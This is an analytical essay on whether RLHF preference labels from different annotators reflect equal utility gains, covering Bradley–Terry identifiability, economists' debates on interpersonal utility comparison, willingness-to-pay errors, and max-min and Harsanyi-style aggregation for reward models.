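# Whether pairwise preference labels from different annotators reflect equal utility

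## What a preference label records and what training assumes about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' output. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. A preference label is the record of that choice. A developer collects many thousands of labels and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The labels come from many people, and the standard procedure weights them all equally.

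Two annotators can pick the same response even though the choice matters much more to one than to the other. One may find the losing response useless, while the other finds it nearly as good as the winner. Economists and philosophers describe this difference using utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person, or how good that person judges it to be. A gain is the difference in one person's utility between two outcomes. If identical labels stood for identical gains, adding up labels would roughly measure how much people benefit in total. Whether identical labels do stand for identical gains depends partly on people and partly on the mathematics of training.

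### Collecting the labels

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, using rankings from about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four gave 6 labels and a ranking of nine gave 36. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this conversion from rankings to pairs as common practice.

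Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI instructed contractors to work out what the prompt's writer had wanted. So the utility behind an InstructGPT label is a contractor's estimate of how good the response would be for someone else, not a benefit the contractor receives.

Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, without ties, from Anthropic's early work. Anthropic, like other developers, still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of each preference. Lambert adds that the most popular models now use data from professional workforces, along with an unknown share of AI-generated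 labels, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

An annotator may also have no settled preference for a label to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the RLHF pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. According to the paper, labels in practice range from reports of stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them.

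### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, the developer needs a rule that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. For one person choosing between responses a and b it reads

P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here u is the person's utility, u(a) − u(b) is the gain from getting a instead of b, and β is a noise parameter that sets how reliably the person chooses the response with higher utility for a given gain. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the better response. With β fixed, mistakes are most likely when the gain is small. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this as the important way in which the model matches human behavior.

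*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a utility for each response, adds a random error drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and has the annotator pick the response with the higher total. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. β is smaller when the errors are more spread out.

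Now take a whole dataset. In each label an annotator s chose a response w and rejected a response l. A statistician who kept the annotators apart would look for the utilities and noise parameters that maximise the log-likelihood

Σ log σ(βₛ(uₛ(w) − uₛ(l))),

with the sum running over all labels. The standard method gives everybody the same u and the same β. Writing r for the product βu leaves

Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

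The loss no longer includes the subscript s, so a developer could randomly shuffle the annotators' names among the labels and get the same reward model. The InstructGPT loss has this form, averaged over the pairs in each ranking. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explicitly state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, objects that dropping the annotator index mixes up differences between raters with differences between responses. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, keeps the same likelihood and so the same assumption. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead adopts a separate reward function for each type of person.

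In a pooled fit, the difference between two responses' scores measures the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one to the other, which is how Ouyang and colleagues describe it. If k out of n labels on a pair favour a, the log-likelihood for that pair alone peaks where r(a) − r(b) = log(k/(n − k)). If 73 labels in 100 favour a, for example, the difference is about 1.

Very different groups of annotators can produce the same log odds. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model assumes each annotator's choice is fixed and the randomness comes from which annotator the developer draws. The same formula also follows if everyone has the same tastes and chooses inconsistently. A reward difference of 1 could therefore mean that every annotator has a 73% chance of choosing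 option *a*, or that 73% of annotators firmly favour option *a* and 27% firmly favour option *b*.

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a rate that could reflect either random error or consistent differences in preference. Assuming for simplicity that all pairs are alike, labelers would agree this often if they all preferred the same response but each chose it only about 84% of the time, erring at random otherwise. They would agree just as often if 84% of labelers always chose one response and the remaining 16% always chose the other.

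Sun and colleagues note that each pair usually gets a single comparison, so real datasets hold even less information about any one pair. The scores come from a neural network that generalises across similar text, so the size of the reward gap on one pair depends heavily on labels that other people gave to other pairs.

### Noise and gain

A single label indicates which response an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. It can also be wrong, because a noisy annotator sometimes picks the worse response. If one person judges the same pair many times and picks a with frequency p, then log(p/(1 − p)) equals β times the gain, but repetition can't separate β from the gain.

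Suppose an annotator, Ana, gains 2 from a over b and has a β of 0.5, while another, Joel, gains 0.5 and has a β of 2. The product is 1 for both, and σ(1) is 0.73, so each of them picks a 73% of the time. Ana gains four times as much as Joel but chooses less consistently, and collecting more of their choices on this pair would not reveal either difference.

The confusion changes the outcome if Ana and Joel disagree. Suppose Joel instead gains 0.5 from b. Ana picks a 73% of the time and Joel picks it 27% of the time. The pooled labels split evenly, so the reward model gives the two responses equal scores, although Ana would gain 2 from a and Joel would lose only 0.5.

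Within one person, choice rates can show the relative size of utility differences, provided that β stays constant. If someone picks a over b 73% of the time and c over d 88% of the time, the utility gap between c and d is about twice the gap between a and b, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) rules out even that comparison by letting β vary from pair to pair with the annotator's attention. It also allows for default leanings towards one answer that are unrelated to quality. It shows that for any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. A larger reward model, a Bayesian prior or more labels of the same kind therefore cannot by itself identify the true rewards.

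Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies that test to preference models, asking whether an infinite and exhaustive set of preferences would be enough to recover an equivalent reward function. The split between noise and gain is not identifiable from preferences, so separating the two requires a different kind of evidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar failure for a model in which every response has both an average reward and a spread, then fixes it by adding judgements about whether a response clears each of two thresholds. Comparing Ana with Joel this way would also require knowing that they place the thresholds at the same height.

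Keeping the annotators' identities is not enough to compare their gains either. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each crowdworker a separate β but assume one set of rewards for all. Multiplying every reward by some number c and dividing every β by c leaves the likelihood unchanged, so they fix the scale by convention, requiring the rewards to average zero and have a root-mean-square of one. The method can then recover how reliable each worker is relative to the others, but only because it assumes shared rewards. Suppose that Ana and Joel had equal β and ranked everything alike, but each of Ana's gains was four times Joel's. The method would estimate that Ana was four times as reliable. This hardly matters for catching spammers, which is the method's purpose, but it means the method cannot be used to compare gains between annotators.

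### Adding utilities needs a common unit

The same freedom applies to each person's utility scale separately. Replacing u with cu + d, where c is positive, and β with β/c leaves every choice probability unchanged, because d cancels in the subtraction and c cancels against β. The person's choices therefore fit all of these scales equally well, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

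None of this causes trouble until somebody adds two people's utilities. The added constant d is harmless even then, since it raises the total for every option by the same amount. The multiplier c is a different matter. A forum post, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, has a small example with three possible states of the world:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 3 |
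| Second person, large unit of measurement | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second person, small unit of measurement | 0 | 2000 | 1000 |

Measuring the second person's utilities in the large unit gives Z the highest total, 4 against 3 for Y. The small unit gives Y the highest total, 2001 against 1003 for Z, although nobody's preferences have changed. The post's author comments below the post that "there's no such thing as an unweighted sum". That seems right, because writing down the numbers requires choosing a unit for each person's utilities, and those units set the weights.

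A total is therefore meaningful only if a gain of one unit means the same for every person, a condition called unit comparability. It does not require level comparability, the ability to say which of two people is better off overall. In the story of Ana and Joel, the claim that one gain was four times the other depended on assuming unit comparability, which their choices could never have established.

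Reading pooled scores as everybody's utility implicitly chooses a unit. Since r stands for βu, the scores measure each person's gains relative to that person's own noise, and on that scale Ana and Joel gain equally by definition. This choice of unit can be defended, but it does need a defense, because there is a long tradition in economics of denying that people's choices can support any such comparison. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that assuming people's utilities are comparable is one way around the impossibility theorems of social choice, which show that no method of combining preferences can meet every fairness condition at once.

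### Four meanings of "equal"

When someone says that a reward model treats labels as equal, they might have any of these claims in mind:

- Any two labels show equal gains.
- Two people who choose a over b equally often gain equally from it.
- All annotators want the same things, in the sense of having the same utility function.
- All annotators deserve equal weight in the decision.

A reward model fitted to pooled labels assigns a large reward gap to some pairs and a small gap to others, even though each label adds one term to the training loss. The fit therefore does not assume that all labels reflect equal gains in utility, and its results contradict that claim.

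Taken literally as an account of where the labels came from, the pooled fit assumes that annotators have the same utility function and the same β. Together, these assumptions imply that equal choice frequencies show equal gains. Equal frequencies would still show equal gains if annotators had opposite tastes, as long as they had the same β and their utilities were on a common unit, but not if they had identical tastes and different values of β.

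To test whether InstructGPT's labelers shared preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested the models on the group left out. The models predicted the held-out labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The small gap suggests that these contractors mostly had similar preferences, which isn't surprising because they had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. The result is weak evidence about a broader public, and it doesn't measure how much any labeler gained from the response they preferred.

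The claim that annotators should have equal weight is moral or political, so no dataset could confirm it. The pooled sum doesn't quite give them equal weight either, because someone who labels a thousand pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels a hundred. If all annotators had the same utility function, these unequal weights would affect only the precision of the estimate. When their utility functions differ, the weights also help determine which response wins, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the logistic model a social-choice assumption as well as a statistical one. One can also favour equal weight without believing anything about whether annotators gain equally, as most people do with votes in elections.

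The pooled fit does not depend on any of the four claims if the reward model is read only as a forecast of what a randomly drawn annotator would pick. When annotators differ, the model's ranking of options matches, under some conditions, their ranking by Borda count, which is an option's average share of wins against the other options. The model can be good as a forecast, and its accuracy on new labels is a fair test of that.

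Developers then train the model to maximise this score. Liu and colleagues show that in the usual setup, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Scoring one point higher multiplies a response's relative odds by e^(1/τ). The sizes of the gaps therefore matter, and training treats a lead in popularity as if it were a large benefit. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the scores needs to be right, since the purpose of a reward model is to find the good response. This holds where annotators agree on the order. Where they disagree, as when Ana wants a and Joel wants b, the order that maximises their total gain depends on how much each stands to gain.

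## The economic argument that equal payments and choices do not show equal gains

Economists were debating whether one person's gain can be compared with another's long before reward models existed. Their usual example was money, such as whether total satisfaction rises when the government takes £100 from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. Lionel Robbins, a British economist, reported in the 1930s that most of his English colleagues thought it obviously does, but he thought nothing in economics could show this.

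In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) criticizes his colleagues' argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't suffer much. They start from the premise that the more of something a person has, the less they value an additional unit. They apply this to income and conclude that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Robbins accepts the premise, which is about how one person ranks different uses of their own goods. But the conclusion compares two people, and the premise doesn't justify that comparison.

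For Robbins, choices show the order in which a person ranks things. An economist can compare two people's rankings and find that a customer prefers bread to sixpence while the baker prefers sixpence to bread, which is enough to explain why they trade. The rankings don't show who gains more from the sale, and the theory of exchange doesn't require that comparison. Robbins objected to the further assumption that each ranking reflects amounts of satisfaction that an economist could compare between people.

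He compared two disagreements between economists. In the first, they disagree about whether A prefers n to m, and they can settle it by asking A or by offering A both and watching which one A chooses. In the second, they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Asking doesn't settle this, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. Introspection doesn't help either, because A can't look into B's mind.

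Robbins knew that people compare one person's satisfaction with another's all the time. When Western democracies set taxes, they assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He called this assumption a convention and pointed out that other societies had used different ones. If someone from a caste society insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as anyone else, we could find the claim hateful, but we could not refute it.

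The idea that each person's utility scale has a free multiplier goes back at least to the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons. In a passage quoted at the start of *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016), Levy and Peart's history of the subject, Jevons supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. He wrote that nobody would ever discover the difference if it held in the same ratio for everything.

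Robbins's position is easy to exaggerate. He was willing to assume, for convenience, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he even thought that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. But it annoyed him to hear this assumption described as a scientific finding. In his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". Mises Wire, which favours banning interpersonal comparisons of utility from welfare economics, concedes that Robbins did not call them meaningless.

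### What a payment shows

A dollar matters more to some people than to others. Two people may therefore gain different amounts from something even if their willingness to pay, the most money each would give up for it, is the same.

Give Ana an income of $20,000 and Joel one of $200,000, and suppose that both get utility k ln(y) from an income of y. This logarithmic form is a common choice in economics, and it makes an extra dollar worth less as income rises. Losing $10 costs Ana

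k ln(20,000/19,990) ≈ 0.0005k,

and costs Joel

k ln(200,000/199,990) ≈ 0.00005k.

Losing $10 therefore reduces Ana's utility ten times as much as it reduces Joel's. If each would pay at most $10 for an improvement, Ana gains ten times as much utility from it as Joel does.

That calculation gave Ana and Joel the same k. If Joel's k were ten times Ana's, their gains would be equal, but neither would buy anything different. So the complaint that willingness to pay favours the rich relies on a comparison that Robbins said economists could not make. A person can't consistently hold both that $10 means more to the poor and that nobody can know whether it does, but on either view, equal payments don't show equal gains.

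There is another gap between payments and gains, and it arises even for one person. Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, defines the most that someone with wealth ω would pay as the amount m that solves

v(ω) − v(ω − m) = Δu,

where v is the utility of money and Δu is the gain from whatever they are buying. An economist who watches somebody pay a price p learns only that m is at least p. The gain is then at least v(ω) − v(ω − p), and it could be much larger. Say Ana and Joel both buy something for $10, but Ana would have stopped at $11 and Joel at $500. With the logarithmic utility above, Joel gains about four and a half times as much as Ana, even though the lower bound that the purchase puts on her gain is ten times the bound on his. And each bound is in the payer's own units, since it depends on that person's v.

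Willingness to pay also stops rising with the gain once it reaches the most a person can pay. Someone who would give up everything they own for a medical treatment cannot offer more for one that is twice as good.

Even an honest answer measures how much a person wants something, which may differ from how much they get out of it because people make mistakes about what will satisfy them. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, complained that economists used the word "utility" for both. He also quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who did not judge his own pleasures greater or smaller in proportion to how strongly they moved him to act. Preference labels have the same weakness, since an annotator can strongly prefer a confident response and be worse off for believing it.

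### How large the errors can be

Bar-Gill examines how wrong a government could go by treating what people would pay for a policy as a measure of how much they gain from it. In his example, one policy helps only a richer person, another helps only a poorer person, and the government picks the policy whose beneficiary would pay more. He asks how many times larger the poorer person's gain could be than the richer person's while the government still picks the policy that helps the richer person. He assumes that everyone gets the same logarithmic utility from wealth, with a scale taken from surveys of happiness.

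He first puts the richer person at the 60th percentile of American wealth, with about $170,000, and the poorer one at the 40th, with about $50,000. The government can then pass over a gain 3.44 times as large as the one it chooses if the policies are small, and 16.67 times as large if they are very big. At the 70th and 30th percentiles, about $280,000 and $19,000, the corresponding figures are 14.29 and 200. For small policies the error is roughly the ratio of the two fortunes, as in the $10 example. It grows for big policies because a large payment uses up more of the smaller fortune, and the poorer person can't offer more than they have.

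These errors arise when somebody else pays for the policy, usually the taxpayer. When the beneficiaries pay, as car buyers do when the government requires a new safety feature, Bar-Gill thinks each person's own willingness to pay is informative, because poorer buyers have more pressing uses for the money. Using a single average figure does harm in that case, because it could make the person at the 30th percentile pay up to 9.38 times what the feature is worth to them.

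When taxpayers fund a policy, it can help to value its benefits at an average figure. American agencies generally use one figure for the value of saving a life across the whole population. A policy that saves 2,000 poor people then ranks above one that saves 1,000 rich people, whereas the ranking might have been reversed if it depended on what the beneficiaries themselves would pay. This works only because everyone cares about staying alive, and to a similar degree. Counting every preference label equally is similar, since each annotator's choice gets the same weight however much it matters to them. By the same reasoning, it should work well where the stakes are similar for everyone and badly where they aren't.

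Bar-Gill also shows how to correct the payments. With the larger wealth gap, the government would multiply the poorer person's offer by between 7.85 and 24.64, depending on the size of the policy, to find what somebody with wealth midway between the two would pay. He calculates both the errors and the correction by assuming, as he acknowledges, that rich and poor have the same utility function. His figures therefore show how much payments differ from gains if that assumption is true, but they can't be evidence for it.

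### Changing the assumption

Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, reanalyzed data from seven surveys that asked people what they would pay to protect or improve places used for recreation. One survey was about saving the Norfolk Broads, a wetland in eastern England, from flooding by the sea. Analysts normally add up the answers in money, implicitly assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. Medin and colleagues assumed instead that the environmental improvement was worth the same to everybody, so people who offered less did so because money mattered more to them.

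This can reverse a decision. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for a cleaner lake and Joel would pay $100, and the project would cost them $30 each. In dollars, Joel gains $70 and Ana loses $20, so the project looks worthwhile, with a total gain of $50. We could instead measure gains in lakes, where one lake is the value each person places on the cleaner lake. Joel then pays 0.3 lakes for a net gain of 0.7, and Ana pays 3 lakes for a net loss of 2. The total is now a loss of 1.3 lakes, even though the amounts Ana and Joel said they would pay have not changed.

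The highest acceptable cost per person is the ordinary average of the offers under the usual assumption, here $55. Under the alternative it is the harmonic mean, here about $18. Medin and colleagues report the ratio between the two, which for offers w equals

mean(w) × mean(1/w).

For Ana and Joel it is about 3. The ratio is 1 if everyone would pay the same amount, and otherwise it is larger.

Across the 18 groups of respondents in the seven surveys, the ratio ranged from about 2 to 307 in the cautious version, which left out everyone who offered nothing or refused in principle to pay. When Medin and colleagues included those people and treated each as offering 5% of the smallest positive offer in the survey, the ratio ranged from 23 to 22,434.

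The upper ends of these ranges are not very reliable. In the group with a ratio of 307, offers ran from half a penny to £1,000, and dropping the single smallest one reduced the ratio to 226. In another group, with about 1,800 positive offers, dropping one person reduced the ratio from 11 to 5.9. The lower end is more reliable, since one survey gave ratios near 2 in all four of its groups, and removing the smallest offer barely changed them. Even a factor of 2 halves the cost that the public should be willing to bear.

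Whether a project passes can depend on how the analysis treats people who offered nothing. One survey concerned a project that would cost between $43 and $65 per household. Under the alternative assumption, the highest acceptable cost was between $85 and $97 when the analysis left those people out, so the project still passed. When it included them and treated them as offering a tiny amount, the highest acceptable cost fell to $1.30, and the project failed. Medin and colleagues say that their assumption is as valid in theory as the usual one, and that no accepted method exists for deciding between the two.

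The problem would mostly disappear for ordinary goods in a competitive market. Shoppers buy bread until another loaf is worth just its price to them, so at the margin they all trade bread against money at the same rate. A lake is different because everybody gets the same one. A language model trained on a pooled reward model is more like the lake, because its users share one set of trained behaviours and someone who cares a lot about one behaviour can't buy more of it.

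### Replies in defence of comparing and adding

The obvious response to Robbins is that people do compare gains, and often seem to do so correctly. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, begins with one person comparing three situations: their present one, the same one with an ant bite, and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. Someone who believed only in rankings could put the three in order, but could not say that the gap between the first two is smaller than the gap between the last two. Ng finds it incredible that anyone holds that view.

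His example is about one person, but it extends easily to two. If an ant bites Ana and Joel falls into the acid, Joel has clearly lost more. Ng argues, against Robbins, that this is a judgement of fact, though a subjective one. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare and someone who wants to minimise it could agree about who gains more and still recommend opposite policies, because the value judgement enters when they decide what to do.

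Ng also thinks that the belief that minds are inaccessible to one another relies on the idea of a soul. He argues that if minds are the product of evolved brains, comparing utility between people should be possible in principle, and he has proposed a unit based on the smallest difference a person can notice. Economists already make such comparisons sometimes. James Mirrlees's model of income tax, for example, adds up people's utilities on the assumption that they are comparable. But Ng grants that measuring and comparing utility is far harder in practice than finding out what people prefer.

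Robbins's argument seems to me weaker against large differences than against small ones. In Ng's terms, it is easy to compare acid with ants but hard to compare two moderately good holidays. Preference labels include both kinds of case. A wrong medicine dose plainly matters more to the person asking than a slightly clumsy line matters to someone who wanted a birthday poem. But the evidence for that comes from reading the prompts, since the annotators' clicks would look the same in both cases.

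Ng accepts that paying twice as much need not mean gaining twice as much, but he still recommends that policymakers add up payments without weights, treating "a dollar as a dollar". He argues that governments should address inequality through taxes and transfers instead. High earners decide how hard to work based on what their earnings will get them. If the government also favours the poor when choosing projects, it discourages high earners as much as a tax that achieved the same equality would, and it chooses worse projects. He makes exceptions for cases such as hard drugs, where people's choices are a poor guide to their own good.

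This defence doesn't apply well to reward models. It works because the tax system can compensate the people who lose from the project. If a pooled reward model favours a majority's mild preference over that of a minority with a lot at stake, no transfer compensates the minority.

One can also defend adding up payments or clicks as a way of giving each person an equal say, without claiming that their gains are equal. Robbins left room for this by allowing people to justify equal treatment by convenience or moral principle. The defence suits clicks better than payments, because a click counts the same whoever makes it, while adding up payments gives more say to people with more money.

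### From payments to clicks

Ana and Joel can each choose the response they prefer, because choosing takes a moment's attention and no money. Joel's extra $180,000 a year doesn't make his choice count for more than Ana's. The errors that Bar-Gill calculated come from differences in wealth, so they have no direct counterpart in preference labels.

But the budget also makes a payment informative. When Ana pays $10, she shows that her gain is worth at least as much to her as whatever else she would have bought with the money. When she clicks on a response, she gives up only the other response, so even if she never makes mistakes, the click shows only that her gain is greater than zero. Annotation schemes that attach payments to choices can raise this lower bound on her gain, but they also reintroduce the wealth effect.

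Annotators' gains still have no common unit. If one annotator gained ten times as much as everyone else from every better response, like the member of the privileged caste in Robbins's example, their labels could differ only by being more consistent. The developer could infer larger gains from that consistency only by assuming the same noise parameter for everyone. Like the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction in public finance, this assumption makes the calculation possible, but the choices themselves can't confirm it.

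Assuming equal noise is also harder to defend as a convention than assuming equal capacity for satisfaction, which at least expresses the idea that people matter equally. The equal-noise assumption makes a careful annotator appear to gain more than a hurried one with the same utilities, and there is no moral reason to count the careful annotator's gains as larger.

### When equal counting needs no claim about gains

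This matters only if the labels are supposed to measure how much people gain. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles annotators might play. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They might provide evidence about something, such as whether a response is true or what the community finds offensive. Or they might have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

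InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured contractors who agreed with them. In this role, a label is a guess about what the designers would choose. Disagreement between contractors is mostly error, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Counting labels equally makes sense if the contractors guess about equally well, regardless of how much any of them gains from a response.

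Much the same holds when annotators give evidence about facts. Coyne appeals to the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If some annotators know more than others, a developer has reason to give their labels more weight, regardless of how much they care.

To learn a community's preferences, a developer needs a representative sample and needs to keep the percentages. If 60% of the sample prefer a response, Coyne would have the developer record the 60% instead of declaring a winner, because the aim is to learn how opinion is spread. Counting each person's choice equally estimates that spread correctly without comparing how much each person gains. But it isn't enough if the developer wants to know how much good each response would do the community, because the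 60% could be mildly pleased and the other 40% badly let down, and the percentage would not show this.

The idea of an equal say concerns authority. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions count because of who its members are, so they have to be a random or representative selection of the public. Majority rule is the usual starting point, and it appeals partly because people who lose one vote may win others. A minority that loses every time does not get that benefit, and Coyne allows that a developer might give such groups extra weight. An equal say can support choosing the response that most people voted for, but developers usually need more than that, and it gives no reason to treat a score gap twice as large as twice the benefit.

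Developers often leave the annotator's role unclear. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a reader of these instructions could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Ana might choose what she thinks OpenAI wants while Joel chooses what he likes. Their labels would go into the same total, but only Joel's would have anything to do with the annotator's own gain.

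## Theory of when different people's utilities share a unit

A developer who wants labels to measure total gains has to put different people's gains on one scale. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible. *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a set of slides by Kopec and Wang for a Harvard class, quotes computer scientists who wrote that comparable utilities are "rarely disputed" and an economist who called comparing them "scientifically impossible". One difficulty is that "comparable" can mean several things, and different ways of combining utilities require different kinds of comparability.

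### What sums and minimums need

The economist Amartya Sen sorted these meanings out in the 1970s. His idea was that two sets of utility numbers can describe exactly the same facts, and a rule for combining utilities should then rank the options the same way whichever set it starts from. What counts as "the same facts" depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful:

| What one can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that should make no difference |
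|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiply each person's utilities by their own positive number and add their own constant |
| Gains (unit comparability) | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each person |
| Levels (level comparability) | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Gains and levels | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant for everyone |

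Suppose Ana and Joel have these utilities from two responses:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 |
| Joel | 5 | 3 |

B has the higher total, 7 against 6. It is also better for the worse-off person, who gets 3 under B and 1 under A. Adding 10 to both of Ana's numbers makes the totals 17 and 16, so B still has the higher total. But Joel is now the worse off under both responses, and he prefers A, so a rule that protects the worst-off person switches to A. Unlike summing, that rule needs level comparability.

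Squaring all four original numbers has the opposite effect. B still has the higher minimum, 9 against 1, but A now has the higher total, 26 against 25. Summing utilities requires gains to be comparable between people, while protecting the worst-off person requires only a ranking of who is better off.

### Max-min objectives for reward models

Some methods for training language models on diverse preferences try to protect the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a separate reward model for each group of people, and then trains one language model to maximise

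minₘ E[rₘ(response)] − (a penalty for moving away from the starting model),

where rₘ is the reward model of group m and E is the average over prompts and the responses the language model gives. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells society to maximise the lowest utility anyone has. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes this as the de facto framework for treating groups with different preferences fairly, and keeps the objective while changing how the reward models learn.

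The max-min objective needs more comparability than the simple minimum in the example of Ana and Joel. A group's expected reward is an average over many responses, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. Squaring the rewards, or doubling one group's rewards, could change which group has the lowest average. The objective therefore needs both unit and level comparability, whereas maximising the average reward across groups needs only unit comparability. Max-min assumes more about how people compare than averaging does, although people sometimes choose it because they distrust averaging across people who differ.

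Preference labels are a particularly poor source for the extra assumption. The training loss depends only on differences between rewards, so a developer can add 10 to every score from one group's reward model and fit that group's labels exactly as well. That group might then no longer rank as the worst off. A developer can choose a zero point by convention, for instance by setting the average score of the starting model's responses to zero for every group. But then the "worst-off" group is the one that has improved least, which may not be the one that the model serves worst.

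One way round this comes from research on electricity. When too many solar panels feed a local grid, its operator has to tell some households to cut their output. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, think it hard to justify assuming that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. They have the operator maximise

minᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)/(uᵢᵐᵃˣ − uᵢ⁰),

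where uᵢ⁰ is household i's utility at an agreed fallback and uᵢᵐᵃˣ is the most it could have if nobody else used the grid. Multiplying a household's utilities by 10, or adding 10 to them, leaves its fraction unchanged. A developer could do the same with the starting model as the fallback and each group's best attainable model as the top.

Suppose people's utilities can't be compared at all. Sen proved that a continuous rule must then always follow one particular person's preferences if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's utilities from those two. Matt and colleagues avoid this result by letting the reference points affect the ranking too. They treat the choice of reference points as a decision the operator has to defend. In their setting, it amounts to deciding how much access to the grid each household is entitled to.

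### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Averaging still needs a common unit. The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a version with these conditions:

- Everyone has preferences over lotteries between a finite set of outcomes, and an observer ranks the same lotteries on behalf of society.
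- All of these preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, so one can represent each of them with numbers on outcomes, and a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of those numbers.
- If everyone likes lottery p at least as much as q, so does the observer, and if someone also strictly prefers p, the observer strictly prefers it.
- For each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

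It follows that the observer must rank lotteries by

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is person i's expected utility and the weights wᵢ are all positive. This is a substantial result, since the conditions do not mention addition. It rules out an observer who ranks lotteries by the lowest expected utility, for example.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. An observer who counts Ana's utility a hundred times as heavily as Joel's satisfies every condition, and so does one who counts them equally. "Equally" also doesn't mean much yet, because the weights depend on the scale of each person's utility numbers. If somebody multiplies all of Joel's numbers by 10, the observer's ranking stays the same only if Joel's weight falls to a tenth. The weights are unique once the utility numbers are fixed, but the theorem's conditions don't fix those numbers.

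Sen, and later Weymark, also questioned whether the theorem is about wellbeing at all. Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting b for certain and a coin toss between her favourite option, a, and her least favourite, c. Her expected utility for b is then exactly halfway between those for a and c. But she would make the same choices between lotteries whether b really is halfway between them in how good it is for her, or is closer to c and she dislikes taking risks. If wellbeing is a curved function of the expected-utility numbers, the observer's weighted sum is not a weighted sum of wellbeing.

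Some economists respond by reading the weights as the observer's own comparisons between people. If the observer gives Joel a weight of 2 and Ana a weight of 1, one of Joel's units counts for as much as two of Ana's. This reading describes the observer's comparison but doesn't justify it. Preference labels also provide less of the information the theorem uses, because annotators hardly ever choose between lotteries. They compare one finished response with another.

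### A good that adds the same amount for everyone

A shared unit could come from something outside the people being compared. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem rules out such comparisons, said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Caradonna and Raines (2026) repeat this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and specify what that something would have to be.

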